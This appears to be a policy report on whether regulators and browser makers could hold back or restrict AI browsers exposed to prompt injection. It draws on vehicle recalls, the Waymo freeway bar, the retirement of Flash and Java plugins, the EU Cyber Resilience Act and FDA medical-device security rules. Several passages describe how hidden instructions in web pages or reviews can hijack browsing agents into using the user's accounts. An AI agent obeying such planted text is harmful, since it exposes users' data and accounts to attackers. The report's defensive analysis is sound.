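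In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while a journalist from Wired magazine, who had agreed to the test, was driving it on a highway. They got in through the entertainment system, which had a mobile connection, and from there could send commands to other parts of the car. They cut the power to the wheels on the highway and later disabled the brakes at low speed.

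Three days after Wired published the story, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. It sent owners a USB stick with new software, and the mobile network blocked the route that the researchers had used. The company said it knew of no injuries, had found no defect and was acting out of caution. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, then investigated whether entertainment systems that the same supplier had sold to other carmakers had the same weakness. It closed that inquiry in January 2016 without extending the recall.

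The Jeep case is the best precedent for acting on a demonstration alone. Researchers hacked the car with the driver's consent, and there were no known victims. But a stranger who can disable the brakes can kill someone, so nobody had to argue about whether the harm counted. Fiat Chrysler also had a repair ready, whereas no maker of AI browsers has one for prompt injection.

Under guidance it issued in September 2016, NHTSA treats software as motor vehicle equipment, so a software fault can be grounds for a recall, just as a faulty brake pad can. To decide whether a risk is unreasonable, the agency considers how likely the harm is, how often it might happen and how severe it would be. It gives a cyberattack as one example of a harm. The agency gives low frequency less weight when the possible harm is substantial. A software weakness can therefore be a defect before anyone has been hurt, although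 not every weakness will be.

A draft of the guidance, published that April, had listed more specific questions about security weaknesses:

- How long ago did someone discover the weakness?
- How much expertise does an attacker need?
- Is information about how the system works public?
- How long does the attacker have to act?
- Does the attack need special equipment?

AI browsers would do badly on most of these questions. Researchers have known about prompt injection for years, an attacker needs no special equipment, and hidden text can stay on a page indefinitely. How much expertise an attacker needs is the most debatable question, because beginners often fail but can copy an attack that already works.

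### California's freeway bar on Waymo

Regulators can sometimes restrict a product's use instead of removing it entirely. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless cars run by Waymo, a robotaxi company, from the state's freeways but not from city streets. The restriction covers Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

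Six days earlier, three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The DMV said there was an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo said nobody was hurt in the Highway 101 incident and the cars did not hit anything.

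California's order did not apply in other states, but Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides there too. It had offered them in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). This was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted its freeway rides in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). A company that has resumed a service and then had to stop it again will presumably find it harder to persuade the regulator to allow another restart.

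California's bar on Waymo's driverless cars using freeways is what this report calls a hold on one function. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) describes the bar as temporary, and Waymo says it is working with the DMV to resume. The reason was a behaviour fault rather than a security flaw, since nobody had tricked the cars into the construction zone, but the same approach would suit AI browsers. A regulator could stop their agents from acting inside bank and email accounts but still let people use them to summarise news articles.

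The DMV could move quickly because Waymo needs its permission to run driverless cars. OpenAI and Perplexity needed no permit to release their AI browsers, so regulators had no permit to restrict.

### Germany's talking doll and listening watches

Two German cases in 2017 show that a government can take a product off sale over privacy alone. In February, the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications, banned a talking doll called My Friend Cayla. The doll's Bluetooth connection to a phone had no proper protection, so a stranger nearby could listen to a child through its microphone or speak through the doll.

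The agency relied on a German law that prohibited people from making, selling or owning a transmitter that looked like an ordinary object and could secretly record others. Because owning the doll was illegal, the agency told parents to destroy it, but did not plan to prosecute them. This is harsher than an ordinary recall, in which the customer gets a repair or some money.

In November, the agency banned children's smartwatches with a listening function. Parents could use an app to make the watch call them without the child or anyone nearby noticing, and the agency found that some parents were using this to listen to teachers during lessons. Watches without this function remained legal.

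The watch ban is the more useful comparison because it applied to a category the agency defined by function, whoever the manufacturer was. A manufacturer could sell its watches again once it removed the banned function. But neither case rested on a general rule about security. A doll with a well-protected Bluetooth connection might still have counted as a disguised microphone, and the watches were illegal even when they worked as intended. This law would not cover an AI browser, because a browser is not disguised as something else.

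### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, is a product law specifically about security. It applies to most hardware and software that connects to a device or network. It also covers processing on the maker's own servers that the product needs for one of its functions, so it covers the models behind most AI browsers.

Makers will have to supply products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". They must also assess the security risks, choose secure default settings, limit the ways an attacker can get in, and reduce the damage a successful attack can do. After the sale, they must fix vulnerabilities without delay.

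National authorities will be able to investigate a product that seems to present a "significant cybersecurity risk". A risk is significant if the product's technical characteristics suggest a high likelihood of a security incident and that incident could have a severe impact, including "considerable material or non-material loss or disruption". Loss of money or private data qualifies, even if no one is injured. If the product breaks the rules, an authority can require the maker to correct, withdraw or recall it, and can restrict sales itself if the maker does too little. In some circumstances, an authority can also act against a product that complies with the rules.

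The EU's General Product Safety Regulation mentions security features only where an attack could affect the product's safety. The EU has separate recall powers for medical devices and for AI systems covered by its AI Act.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies extra scrutiny to browsers, listing "standalone and embedded browsers" in the lower of its two classes of important products. A maker can assess its own browser only if it fully applies recognised standards or an accepted certification scheme. Otherwise it needs an outside assessor.

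It is less clear that every AI browser would fall in the browser class, because classification depends on a product's core function. Including a browser in a larger product does not by itself put that product in the class. Comet is plainly a browser, but Anthropic's extension for Chrome and the ChatGPT desktop app that took over the agent from Atlas may not be. Two products with nearly the same agent and the same weakness could therefore face different checks, though the basic security requirements would apply to both.

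Most of this is still in the future. These dates matter most for AI browsers:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Makers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe security incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | The main security requirements, the assessment rules, and the powers to withdraw and recall products |

The reporting duty is therefore already in force. A maker that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. The duty covers products that were on the market before it began. It applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious attacker has exploited the flaw in someone's system without permission, so a researcher's demonstration would not trigger it. These reports could eventually help show how often criminals hijack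 AI browsers, if the authorities publish enough of what they receive.

Products already on the market in December 2027 will have to meet the main requirements only if the maker substantially modifies them after that. AI browsers change so often that few are likely to stay exempt for long, but there may be arguments about which updates are substantial.

### Is prompt injection a "known exploitable vulnerability"?

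It is easy to argue that prompt injection is a known exploitable vulnerability under the Act. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could use effectively "under practical operational conditions". OpenAI has publicly accepted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, so the company can hardly claim not to know about it. Wang and colleagues' results for Atlas suggest that attacks can work in fairly ordinary use.

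It is hard to decide what counts as the vulnerability. If it is the general tendency of language models to follow instructions in the text they read, then after December 2027 it would be illegal in the EU to sell AI browsers, email assistants and most other agents that read text from strangers. Lawmakers probably did not intend that. The requirement also applies "on the basis of" the maker's own risk assessment, so companies can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

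Alternatively, the vulnerability could be a single attack that works on one version of a product. Companies already treat some prompt injections this way. In 2025, Microsoft blocked an attack on its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant and listed it in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, like any other bug. This interpretation is workable, but it is weak because a maker could comply by blocking one wording at a time.

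The narrower interpretation seems more likely to prevail, and it would still give the authorities some grounds to act. Under the full rules, a company that closed or ignored a report of a working attack, as LayerX says Perplexity did, would be supplying a product with a specific flaw it had been told about, and the authorities could object without needing a theory about language models.

The requirements to limit attackers' ways in and to reduce the damage look more useful for the general weakness. A maker could meet them by restricting what a hijacked agent can do, even if the model remains easy to fool. An authority could then ask why a browser lacks protections that researchers have shown to be feasible. Authorities cannot yet do this under the Act, and no regulator or court will have applied these requirements to a product before the end of 2027.

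### How many recalled products people return or repair

A hold is more valuable if recalls work badly, because a dangerous product is hard to get back once people have it. Recalls of physical products miss many units, though the figures vary a lot.

| Products | Share corrected | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles recalled in the US in 2024 | 73.4% | Repairs, and inspections that found no repair necessary |
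| Tyres, child seats and other vehicle equipment recalled in 2024 | About 12% to 57%, depending on the type | The same |
| US consumer products, 865 cases closed in 2014–2016 | 65% | Stock held by makers and shops as well as products in homes |
| US children's products | 22% | Only recalls with usable company reports |

The vehicle and equipment figures are from NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026). Cars have higher completion rates largely because owners register them with the state, so manufacturers know where to send recall notices. Even so, the average rate for vehicles has stayed between about 61% and 73% since 2014. Manufacturers supply the numbers, and NHTSA acknowledged in *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) that it cannot check them independently.

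The 65% rate for consumer products in *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) is surely higher than the rate for products in people's homes, because a shop can return a whole pallet of unsold goods at once. The 22% figure comes from the campaign group Kids In Danger, as reported in 6abc's *Nonprofit dedicated to protecting children releases report on recall effectiveness*. The group found only 36% of companies' monthly progress reports sufficient, so its figure may not represent recalls in general.

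The consumer figures may also be too pessimistic, because someone who hears about a recalled toy may just throw it away, which removes the danger but does not count as a correction. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), an audit by a congressional watchdog, criticised the CPSC for relying on corrections as its only measure. In a CPSC study of 32 recalls, about a quarter of the people thought to be using the products contacted the company. That may mean most users either did not hear about the recall or did not care enough to call.

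A recall can also begin before a repair is available. Between 2021 and 2025, manufacturers had a final remedy ready within two months for 79% of vehicle recalls, but those recalls covered only 53% of the recalled vehicles. About six million vehicles waited more than a year for one. For the most dangerous faults, the manufacturer may tell owners not to drive the car, or to park it away from buildings, until the repair is available.

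These return rates are a poor guide to AI browsers, because users don't have to send anything back. Perplexity's agent depends on the company's servers, so Perplexity could switch it off for nearly every user in a day. OpenAI was able to set a date on which Atlas would stop working. Carmakers are also moving toward remote fixes, and recalls in 2025 covered about 4.4 million vehicles that manufacturers could repair at least partly by remote update.

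The argument for withholding hoverboards before sale is that half a million of them are hard to find again once sold. That argument is much weaker for AI browsers, because companies can update them remotely. But a remote update cannot recover data that an attacker has already taken. It also helps only if the company has a working fix or is willing to turn the agent off, and LayerX reports that Anthropic's patch for its Chrome extension failed.

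## How did browser makers block and retire insecure plugins?

Browser makers have already dealt with one insecure category of software, the plugins that ran video, games and business applications inside web pages. From 2013 they blocked dangerous versions for days or weeks at a time, and by early 2021 they had removed plugins almost entirely. The US government gave advice, but the companies made the decisions. Plugins were easier to block and remove because other companies owned most of them and the web had a replacement for them, neither of which is true of AI browsers.

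### How one old plugin put a user at risk on any site

A plugin was a separate program that the browser loaded to show content it could not handle itself. Adobe's Flash played videos, games and animated advertisements. Oracle's Java ran small programs called applets, which some banks, employers and government services relied on. Most plugins connected to the browser through NPAPI, a 1990s interface named after the browser company Netscape. NPAPI plugins first brought web video and audio to a mass audience, according to the Chromium Blog's *Saying Goodbye to Our Old Friend NPAPI* (2013).

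For years, a web page could start a plugin without asking the user. Criminals could break into a local newspaper's website and add a hidden Java applet, even if the newspaper had never used Java. When someone with an old copy of Java visited the site, the browser would start Java, and the applet would exploit a flaw in the old version to install malware without the reader noticing. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, wrote in *Putting Users in Control of Plugins* (2013) that it had seen ready-made attacks on plugins both on malicious sites and on hacked legitimate ones, so avoiding dubious sites was not enough to stay safe.

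Plugin makers could patch each flaw, but the plugins' design made every flaw more dangerous. Google's 2009 developer guide, *NPAPI Plugins*, warned that plugin code had "the full permissions of the current user" and that Chrome did nothing to shield it from malicious input. An attacker who took over a plugin could therefore reach the whole computer. Java limited what an applet could do, but in January 2013 researchers warned of a flaw that let an applet remove those limits.

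### Blocking Java until Oracle patched it

On 10 January 2013, the US government's Computer Emergency Readiness Team warned that criminals were already using this flaw and that it knew of no practical solution. The Department of Homeland Security advised people to disable Java 7 in their browsers. Apple and Mozilla acted within about a day.

Apple blocked the Java 7 plugin using a list of blocked software that Macs download automatically. According to MacRumors' *Apple Blocks Java 7 Plug-in on OS X* (2013), Apple changed the list to require build 19 of the plugin when the newest was build 18. Every copy of Java 7 therefore failed the check, and users didn't have to install anything.

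Mozilla's block was milder. Firefox's click-to-play feature stopped recent versions of Java from loading unless the user clicked to start them, which kept hidden applets from running by themselves. Users could also allow Java permanently on a site they trusted. In *Protecting Users Against Java Vulnerability*, Coates (2013) announced that the block would also cover recent versions of Java 6, and told a reader that Mozilla was being extra cautious in case the flaw was wider than the first reports suggested.

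Both measures put a hold on enabling the plugin, but like a recall, they applied to copies people already had. The hold lifted once the plugin reached a required version, which a computer can check instantly. Oracle released a patched version on 13 January, and Java soon worked on Macs again.

However, Oracle had not fully fixed the original bug, and attack code for the new version was reportedly available, so Mozilla extended its block to that version on 18 January. Apple blocked Java again on 31 January, once more by requiring a version that did not exist yet. Apple did not explain why, but MacRumors' *Apple Once Again Blocks Java 7 Web Plug-in* (2013) cited reports that Oracle had fixed only one of two bugs. Oracle then released early an update planned for 19 February, which fixed at least 50 security holes, according to Krebs on Security (2013). A new version number shows only that the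 maker has changed something, so a hold that depends on a new version also needs someone other than the maker to test the fix.

The government alert, now CISA's *Oracle Java 7 Security Manager Bypass Vulnerability*, listed Oracle's patch but still suggested disabling Java in browsers because new flaws were likely. This concern was based on Java's record, so no single patch could resolve it.

The blocks also cut people off from things they needed. Readers complained under Coates's post that they could not update medical benefits, print postage labels for goods sold on eBay, or take payments through PayPal. Some had missed the button that would have allowed Java, but others said the site they needed never displayed it. Macs had no such button, and one MacRumors reader got into an employer's payroll system only by editing a system file. In *JAVA RELATED ISSUES*, Heberlein (2013) asked a mailing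 list for Mac users in the federal government to imagine Apple's block arriving during a large, time-critical operation. These anecdotes are weak evidence of how many people had trouble, but they suggest that an emergency hold needs some way to make exceptions, because people who cannot get one will look for a way around it. One commenter told Mozilla that without exemptions, companies would turn off its blocking system.

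### The Flash block of July 2015

In July 2015, someone leaked 400 gigabytes of data from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments. The files revealed three unpatched flaws in Flash. Adobe fixed one about two days later, but attackers were also using the other two, so Mozilla blocked the vulnerable versions of Flash in Firefox on 13 July. Users could end the block by installing Adobe's next release, which Gizmodo noted was not blocked.

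Willis (2015) reports in *Flash blocking, exploits, and replacements* that Mozilla normally blocked a plugin only once an update was available, so that users had something safer to move to. It made exceptions for Java and Flash when criminals were exploiting flaws that the makers had not yet fixed. Willis also noted that Mozilla had already blocked Flash six times in 2015, and that the total number of blocks did not seem to be falling. The blocks limited the damage from individual flaws, but new ones kept appearing in Flash, with 314 disclosed in 2015 alone, according to eWeek's *Google to Phase Out Flash Player Support in Chrome*.

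Other browser makers could not block Flash as easily as Mozilla did. Chrome and Internet Explorer 11 had Flash built in, according to eWeek's *Mozilla Blocks Flash in Firefox Thanks to Unpatched Zero-Days*, so Google and Microsoft would have been blocking part of their own products.

The day before Mozilla's block, Facebook's security chief, Alex Stamos, had called on Adobe to announce an end date for Flash and to ask browser makers to disable it that day. Mozilla was blocking Flash only until it was patched, but many news outlets ran the two events together and reported that Mozilla was getting rid of Flash for good. Stamos wanted Flash retired even if it was patched. He argued that a single date, even 18 months away, was the only way to "disentangle the dependencies" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *Is this the end of Adobe Flash?* (2015)). Flash was retired more than five years later.

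### Removing the old plugin interface

By then, Google was already phasing NPAPI out of Chrome. It had announced the plan in September 2013 and closed Chrome's extension store to new NPAPI products the same day. From January 2014, Chrome blocked most of these plugins by default but temporarily exempted the most popular ones. To discourage developers from using NPAPI, Google made the blocks harder to click past in mid-2014, according to The Chromium Projects' *NPAPI deprecation*. The exemptions were to end in January 2015. Chrome would switch NPAPI off in April, with a temporary override for businesses and advanced users, and remove the override in September.

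Google had originally hoped to finish before the end of 2014, but it had said that the timing would depend on how many people still used plugins. Schuh (2014), in *The Final Countdown for NPAPI*, gave the share of Chrome users who launched each plugin in a month:

| Plugin | September 2013 | October 2014 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Earth | 9.1% | 0.1% | 99% |
| Unity (games) | 9.1% | 1.9% | 79% |
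| Java | 8.9% | 3.7% | 58% |
| Facebook | 6% | 3% | 50% |
| Silverlight (Microsoft) | 15% | 11% | 27% |
| Google Talk | 8.7% | 7% | 20% |

Use of Java more than halved in just over a year, but use of Silverlight and Google Talk fell slowly. So Google set the final dates before demand had disappeared.

Mozilla also offered exemptions. Under its *Plugins/Firefox Whitelist* policy, a plugin maker could avoid click-to-play by presenting a credible plan for moving off NPAPI. If Mozilla accepted the plan, the exemption lasted 30 weeks, and the maker could apply for another 24. Mozilla could still block an exempt plugin that turned out to be insecure. In October 2015, Mozilla announced in *NPAPI Plugins in Firefox* that Firefox would drop most NPAPI plugins by the end of 2016, and noted that Chrome and Edge had already removed support for old plugins.

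### The long end of Flash

Mozilla and Google continued to allow Flash for years because most websites used it in 2013. Mozilla's click-to-play plan of that year exempted the current version of Flash, and several readers objected that Flash was the plugin that most needed blocking. Google's plan did not affect Chrome's built-in copy of Flash because that copy did not use NPAPI.

Plugins became easier to retire once browsers could do the same jobs themselves. HTML5, the newer version of the language that web pages are written in, and related standards gave browsers built-in video, 3D graphics, and access to the clipboard, microphone and camera. Phones probably helped too. NPAPI plugins did not run on them, and Adobe had given up on mobile Flash in 2012, so a site that wanted visitors with phones already needed a version without plugins.

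In 2014, about 80% of people using Chrome on a desktop computer visited a page with Flash each day. That share fell to 17% by July 2017 (Laforge, *So long, and thanks for all the Flash*, 2017) and to below 8% by early 2018 (The Loop, *Flash usage declines from 80% in 2014 to under 8% today*, 2018). Google contributed to the decline. In 2016 it proposed that Chrome use HTML5 wherever a site offered it and ask the user before running Flash (Fortune, 2016), and it planned to stop accepting Flash display advertisements in January 2017.

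Adobe announced the end of Flash in July 2017, after most of this decline had already happened. Adobe's *Flash & the Future of Interactive Content* said the company would stop updating and distributing Flash at the end of 2020, a plan it had made with Apple, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. Until then it would keep issuing security patches. On the same day, Microsoft's *The End of an Era* (2017) set out stages in which its browsers would ask more often for permission to run Flash, then turn it off by default, and finally remove it. Microsoft later dropped the plan to turn Flash off by default in its older browsers but kept the removal date (Microsoft, *Adobe Flash end of support on December 31, 2020*, 2019).

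Apple's Safari stopped loading Flash in September 2020, and in October Adobe began prompting people to uninstall it. Adobe ended support on 31 December. From 12 January 2021, according to Adobe, Flash Player blocked content from running, although businesses could still allow particular sites if their browser had not disabled Flash. Businesses could also pay Adobe's partner HARMAN for continued updates.

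Flash's retirement was orderly but slow. Flash stopped running almost eight years after Mozilla decided to exempt it from click-to-play, and in that time its users were exposed to hundreds of newly discovered flaws.

### South Africa's tax forms

Despite three and a half years' notice, some of the online forms that the South African Revenue Service (SARS) used to collect tax returns still needed Flash on 12 January 2021. Those forms stopped working while its branches were closed because of the pandemic. Six days later, SARS (2021) apologised "unreservedly" and explained that it had known support would end but had thought Flash would keep working afterwards.

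The mistake is easier to understand because Adobe announced in 2017 that it would stop updating and distributing Flash, but not that existing copies would stop running. Microsoft did say that Flash would stop running in its own browsers, and Adobe's prompts to uninstall Flash were a further hint, so SARS had some warning. But anyone announcing the end of a product should probably say exactly what will stop working, and on what day.

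SARS had converted its busiest forms first. It told BusinessLive that 44 forms had moved to HTML5 and six had not (*Nothing very flash about Sars's eFiling tech* (2021)). The work was slow because thousands of rules governed what taxpayers could enter in the forms. Taxpayers got until 15 February to file. On 24 January, SARS released its own browser, which could still run Flash (SARS's *Update on Adobe Flash player issues* (2021)). Adobe had stopped issuing patches by then, so unless SARS had arranged for updates from HARMAN, the retirement of Flash, which was meant to protect users, had led a government to give taxpayers an insecure browser.

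### Why the retirement worked

A handful of companies made nearly all the browsers in use and could change them remotely. Once Chrome, Firefox, Edge and Safari had all blocked a plugin, its maker had no other major browser to turn to. If Firefox alone had dropped Flash in 2013, its users could have switched to Chrome within minutes, and some of Mozilla's readers threatened to do so because of click-to-play. A shared end date for Flash removed the incentive to win users by supporting it longer than other browsers.

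The availability of HTML5 as a replacement was probably even more important. Adobe could agree to end Flash because it also sold tools for making HTML5 content, and website owners could rebuild a video player without losing the video. Advance notice gave them time to do the work, and the growing number of prompts gave them a reason not to wait until the last month. Without HTML5, ending Flash on the same date would have broken much of the web, as it broke South Africa's tax forms.

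### Are AI browsers the new Flash?

*Agentic Browser Security*, a review of 2025 by the security company Wiz, leaves open whether AI browsers are so weak by design that people will eventually abandon them, as they did Flash, or are going through early problems like those of the first browsers. AI browsers do resemble plugins in two ways: an untrusted web page can take control of software that has roughly the user's own access, and a patch for one attack leaves the design unchanged.

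But the companies that retired plugins now offer AI agents of their own, including Google's in Chrome and Microsoft's in Edge. The BragJack attack that Ofonagoro described affected both, though Google and Microsoft had already fixed their browsers when the Japanese software site 窓の杜 reported on it in *たった1つの拡張機能で5つのWebブラウザーのAIを乗っ取れちゃう!?* (2026). They can evidently still fix a specific flaw quickly. It is much more doubtful that they would switch off their own agents because of a general weakness.

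Companies did not always protect their own plugins. Google's plan covered its own Earth and Talk plugins, and Microsoft chose not to convert Silverlight to Chrome's newer plugin interface, as Streaming Media's *Chrome's API Shutdown Spells Trouble for Smooth Streaming* reported. But Microsoft was moving the same functions to HTML and JavaScript, so it could still deliver video without the plugin. A company that removed the agent from an AI browser would lose the main feature that distinguishes it from an ordinary browser.

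AI browsers also have no safer replacement, as Flash had in HTML5. An HTML5 player can show the same film as Flash without the plugin's access to the computer, but an agent that books a trip has to read strangers' pages and use the traveller's accounts. An assistant that only summarises pages, like Firefox's, replaces only part of what an AI browser does. SOPGuard may come closer, since it blocked the tested leaks with little loss of function, but it is a research system in one open-source browser. If large browser makers adopted something like it, they would have a safer version to move people to, and a shared deadline for retiring the unsafe versions would make much more sense.

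Click-to-play does not transfer very well either. It worked because the reader of a hacked newspaper site had no reason to start Java there. Someone using an AI browser has asked the agent to read the page, so they have in effect already clicked. Requiring permission for each site would do more to protect the accounts an agent can reach. If the agent needed a click before opening the user's email, a hidden instruction in a hotel review could not make it do so unnoticed, although the user might still approve the request.

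Apple and Mozilla also had better evidence of harm when they blocked Java in 2013, because criminals were already using the flaw and selling ready-made attacks. No comparable evidence is public for AI browsers. A browser maker that applied that standard today would wait for real attacks before switching its agent off. Google used a lower threshold when it permanently retired NPAPI, citing the design's age and its record of crashes and security incidents rather than any particular attack.

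In one respect, AI browsers are easier to withhold than plugins were. Almost no website needs one, and people can still do by hand anything an agent does on a page. Withholding AI browsers today would inconvenience people, whereas blocking Flash in 2013 would have broken a large part of the web. Withholding them will get harder as companies build their work around agents. Kane Narraway, a security leader quoted by Wiz, thinks companies should probably block AI browsers now but should also plan for the time when blocking "isn't an option anymore".

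## When do medical device regulators keep an insecure device off the market?

Medical devices face a security check before they go on sale. Browser plugins needed no approval before people installed them, although browser makers could block one within a day. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new internet-connected pacemaker or infusion pump must first satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is reasonably secure. The FDA can refuse to allow the sale without evidence that anyone has ever attacked such a device.

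The FDA is much more cautious about removing a device that patients already use. It usually asks the maker to repair the device, or tells hospitals to disconnect it from their networks. In the cases below, the FDA knew of no attack that had harmed a patient. Its advice seems to have depended more on how easy the device was to repair and whether patients could do without it.

### What a maker must show before sale

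In December 2022, Congress added section 524B, which covers "cyber devices", to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section took effect the following March. The U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* defines cyber devices as those that include software, can connect to the internet, and have features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The FDA interprets the ability to connect to the internet broadly enough to include a device with a USB port, even if only a repair technician ever uses the port.

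A company that applies to sell a cyber device has three main duties:

- It must give the FDA a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, including how it will disclose them.
- It must design and maintain the device, and the systems connected to it, in a way that gives "reasonable assurance" of security. This includes supplying regular patches, and faster ones for critical flaws.
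- It must list the device's software components, including those from other companies and open-source projects.

When someone finds a flaw in a component that many products share, a hospital can use the parts list to check which of its machines contain it. In December 2021, for example, the FDA warned about Log4j, a widely used piece of logging software that was also in medical devices (Menon, 2026, *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*).

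An application without this information may not reach a full review. Won and Shapiro (2023) reported in *It's the Law Now* that the FDA would add section 524B to its "refuse to accept" checklist that October. A complete application can also fail. The current guidance, FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), gives the hypothetical example of alarm software for a central nursing station. The maker applies through the 510(k) route, which requires showing that the new product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. FDA reviewers notice that the software lacks the encryption needed against a recently discovered threat, and they ask for more test data. If the data is inadequate, the FDA would probably find that the software is not equivalent, even though nobody in the example has attacked a hospital, and the maker could not sell it by that route.

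The guidance, dated 3 February 2026, is not binding, although section 524B is. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) explains that the guidance made only minor changes to the 2025 version. Under the guidance, makers should tell the FDA how independent the testers were of the developers and submit the original report from any outside tester. After release, they should repeat the tests at intervals that depend on the risk, such as once a year. The FDA also warns that a bug too unlikely to matter in ordinary testing may still need fixing if an attacker could exploit it.

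Section 524B applies when a maker submits an application, so a pump that the FDA cleared in 2015 does not have to meet it until the maker changes the pump enough to need a new application. Hospitals keep equipment for years, so many devices in use probably predate the requirement. The FDA has to regulate these older devices through its powers over products already on the market.

### Controlled and uncontrolled risk

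For devices in use, the FDA relies on FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016). When someone reports a vulnerability, the maker does the first assessment itself:

1. It estimates how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw. The probability of an attack is hard to estimate, so the FDA suggests a scoring system that considers, for example, whether the attacker must be near the device, how complex the attack is, and whether working attack code exists. Without data, a maker may also simply assume that an attack will happen.
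2. It estimates how badly a successful attack could hurt a patient, on a scale such as negligible, minor, serious, critical and catastrophic. Negligible means inconvenience or temporary discomfort, and catastrophic means death.
3. It combines the two estimates, taking existing protections into account. A flaw that is hard to exploit may still be unacceptable if it could kill someone.
4. It decides whether the risk is controlled, meaning that the residual risk of patient harm is acceptable, or uncontrolled. The FDA wants a yes-or-no answer even in borderline cases.

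The FDA provides a sample chart for the third step, but leaves each maker to define and document its own process. Two makers could therefore reach different answers about similar flaws. The answer has large consequences:

| | Controlled risk | Uncontrolled risk |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users | No set deadline | Within 30 days, with interim protections and a plan |
| Fixing the flaw | No set deadline; a routine update is enough | Within 60 days |
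| Formal report to the FDA | Generally unnecessary | Required, but the FDA may waive enforcement |

The FDA does not intend to enforce the reporting rule against a maker that meets both deadlines, knows of no death or serious injury linked to the flaw, and actively takes part in a group that shares information about security threats. A maker that misses a deadline has to report in the usual way. If a maker leaves an uncontrolled risk in place, the FDA may conclude that the device is reasonably likely to cause death or serious harm, and may take enforcement action.

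A fix can reduce the risk without removing the flaw. In one of the FDA's examples, a maker has no patch ready and within 30 days tells hospitals to disconnect the device from their networks. This temporarily controls the risk, and the maker sends out a patch before day 60. The guidance also allows such a measure to become the permanent solution if it reduces the risk enough.

"Patient harm" covers physical injury, damage to health and death, but excludes the loss of confidential information. In another example, malware has infected the computer inside a high-risk device and is collecting internet browsing information. The device still treats patients properly, so the maker can call the risk controlled and send out a routine update. A company that applied this test unchanged to an AI browser could also call the risk from most of the attacks in this report controlled.

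### Working a pacemaker through the test

In August 2017, the FDA approved a security update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. They came from St. Jude Medical, which by then belonged to Abbott. CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) describes three flaws and scores each out of 10:

- An attacker could get past the pacemaker's check on who was sending it commands (7.5).
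- An attacker could drain the battery by repeatedly waking the pacemaker's radio (5.3).
- Some models sent patient information without encryption (3.1).

The first flaw was fairly hard to exploit, because an attacker needed a high level of skill and had to be within radio range of the pacemaker. Researchers had demonstrated attacks in public but had not released the code. But an attacker who controlled the pacemaker could change how it paced the heart. For a patient who depends on the device, that would be critical or catastrophic on the FDA's scale.

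This points to an uncontrolled risk. The FDA treats a similar example in its guidance, an implant that a stranger can reprogram, as an uncontrolled risk, even though the flaw is only moderately exploitable and the maker knows of no attacks. The FDA also classed Abbott's update as a recall, which it generally does not do for controlled risks. The battery flaw is probably an uncontrolled risk too. The missing encryption would be a controlled risk on its own, because it exposed only information.

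Abbott's repair carried a risk too. A doctor or nurse had to install it in person, which took about three minutes, while the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats a minute. In Abbott's earlier updates, 0.003% of pacemakers had stopped working completely and 0.023% had lost their settings, according to the FDA announcement reproduced in CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears*. If all 465,000 patients had the update and those rates held, about 14 pacemakers would fail completely and about 107 would lose their settings. No patient was known to have been harmed by the security flaws.

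So the FDA advised doctors to discuss the update at the patient's next regular visit, rather than telling everyone to get it at once. It also advised them to consider updating patients who depended on their pacemakers in a place with temporary pacing equipment, and it recommended against removing the pacemakers as a precaution. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study in which 25% of patients had the update at their next clinic visit, and none of them suffered a pacing failure. Doctors were supposed to decide case by case, so 25% doesn't suggest poor uptake as it would in an ordinary recall.

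The pacemaker case also shows that 60 days can be unrealistic. According to the same article, the vulnerability became known in 2016, so patients waited at least eight months for this update. New pacemakers were easier to deal with because those Abbott made from 28 August 2017 already contained the fix.

### The Symbiq pump and the Contec monitors

The FDA went further with Hospira's Symbiq, a hospital pump that delivers drugs and fluids into a patient's veins. An attacker who got into the hospital's network could take control of the pump and change the dose. On 31 July 2015, the FDA "strongly" encouraged hospitals to stop using it and move to other pumps (*Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Hospira Symbiq Infusion System*). Neither the FDA nor Hospira knew of any injury, or of any unauthorised access to a Symbiq in a health care setting.

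This looks like the strongest precedent for acting before anyone gets hurt, but the circumstances made acting easy. Hospira had already stopped making and distributing the pump for unrelated reasons. According to CISA's *Hospira Symbiq Infusion System Vulnerability* (2015), the company had announced the pump's retirement in 2013 and expected it to be off the market by December 2015. The FDA was mostly asking hospitals to speed up a change they already had to make.

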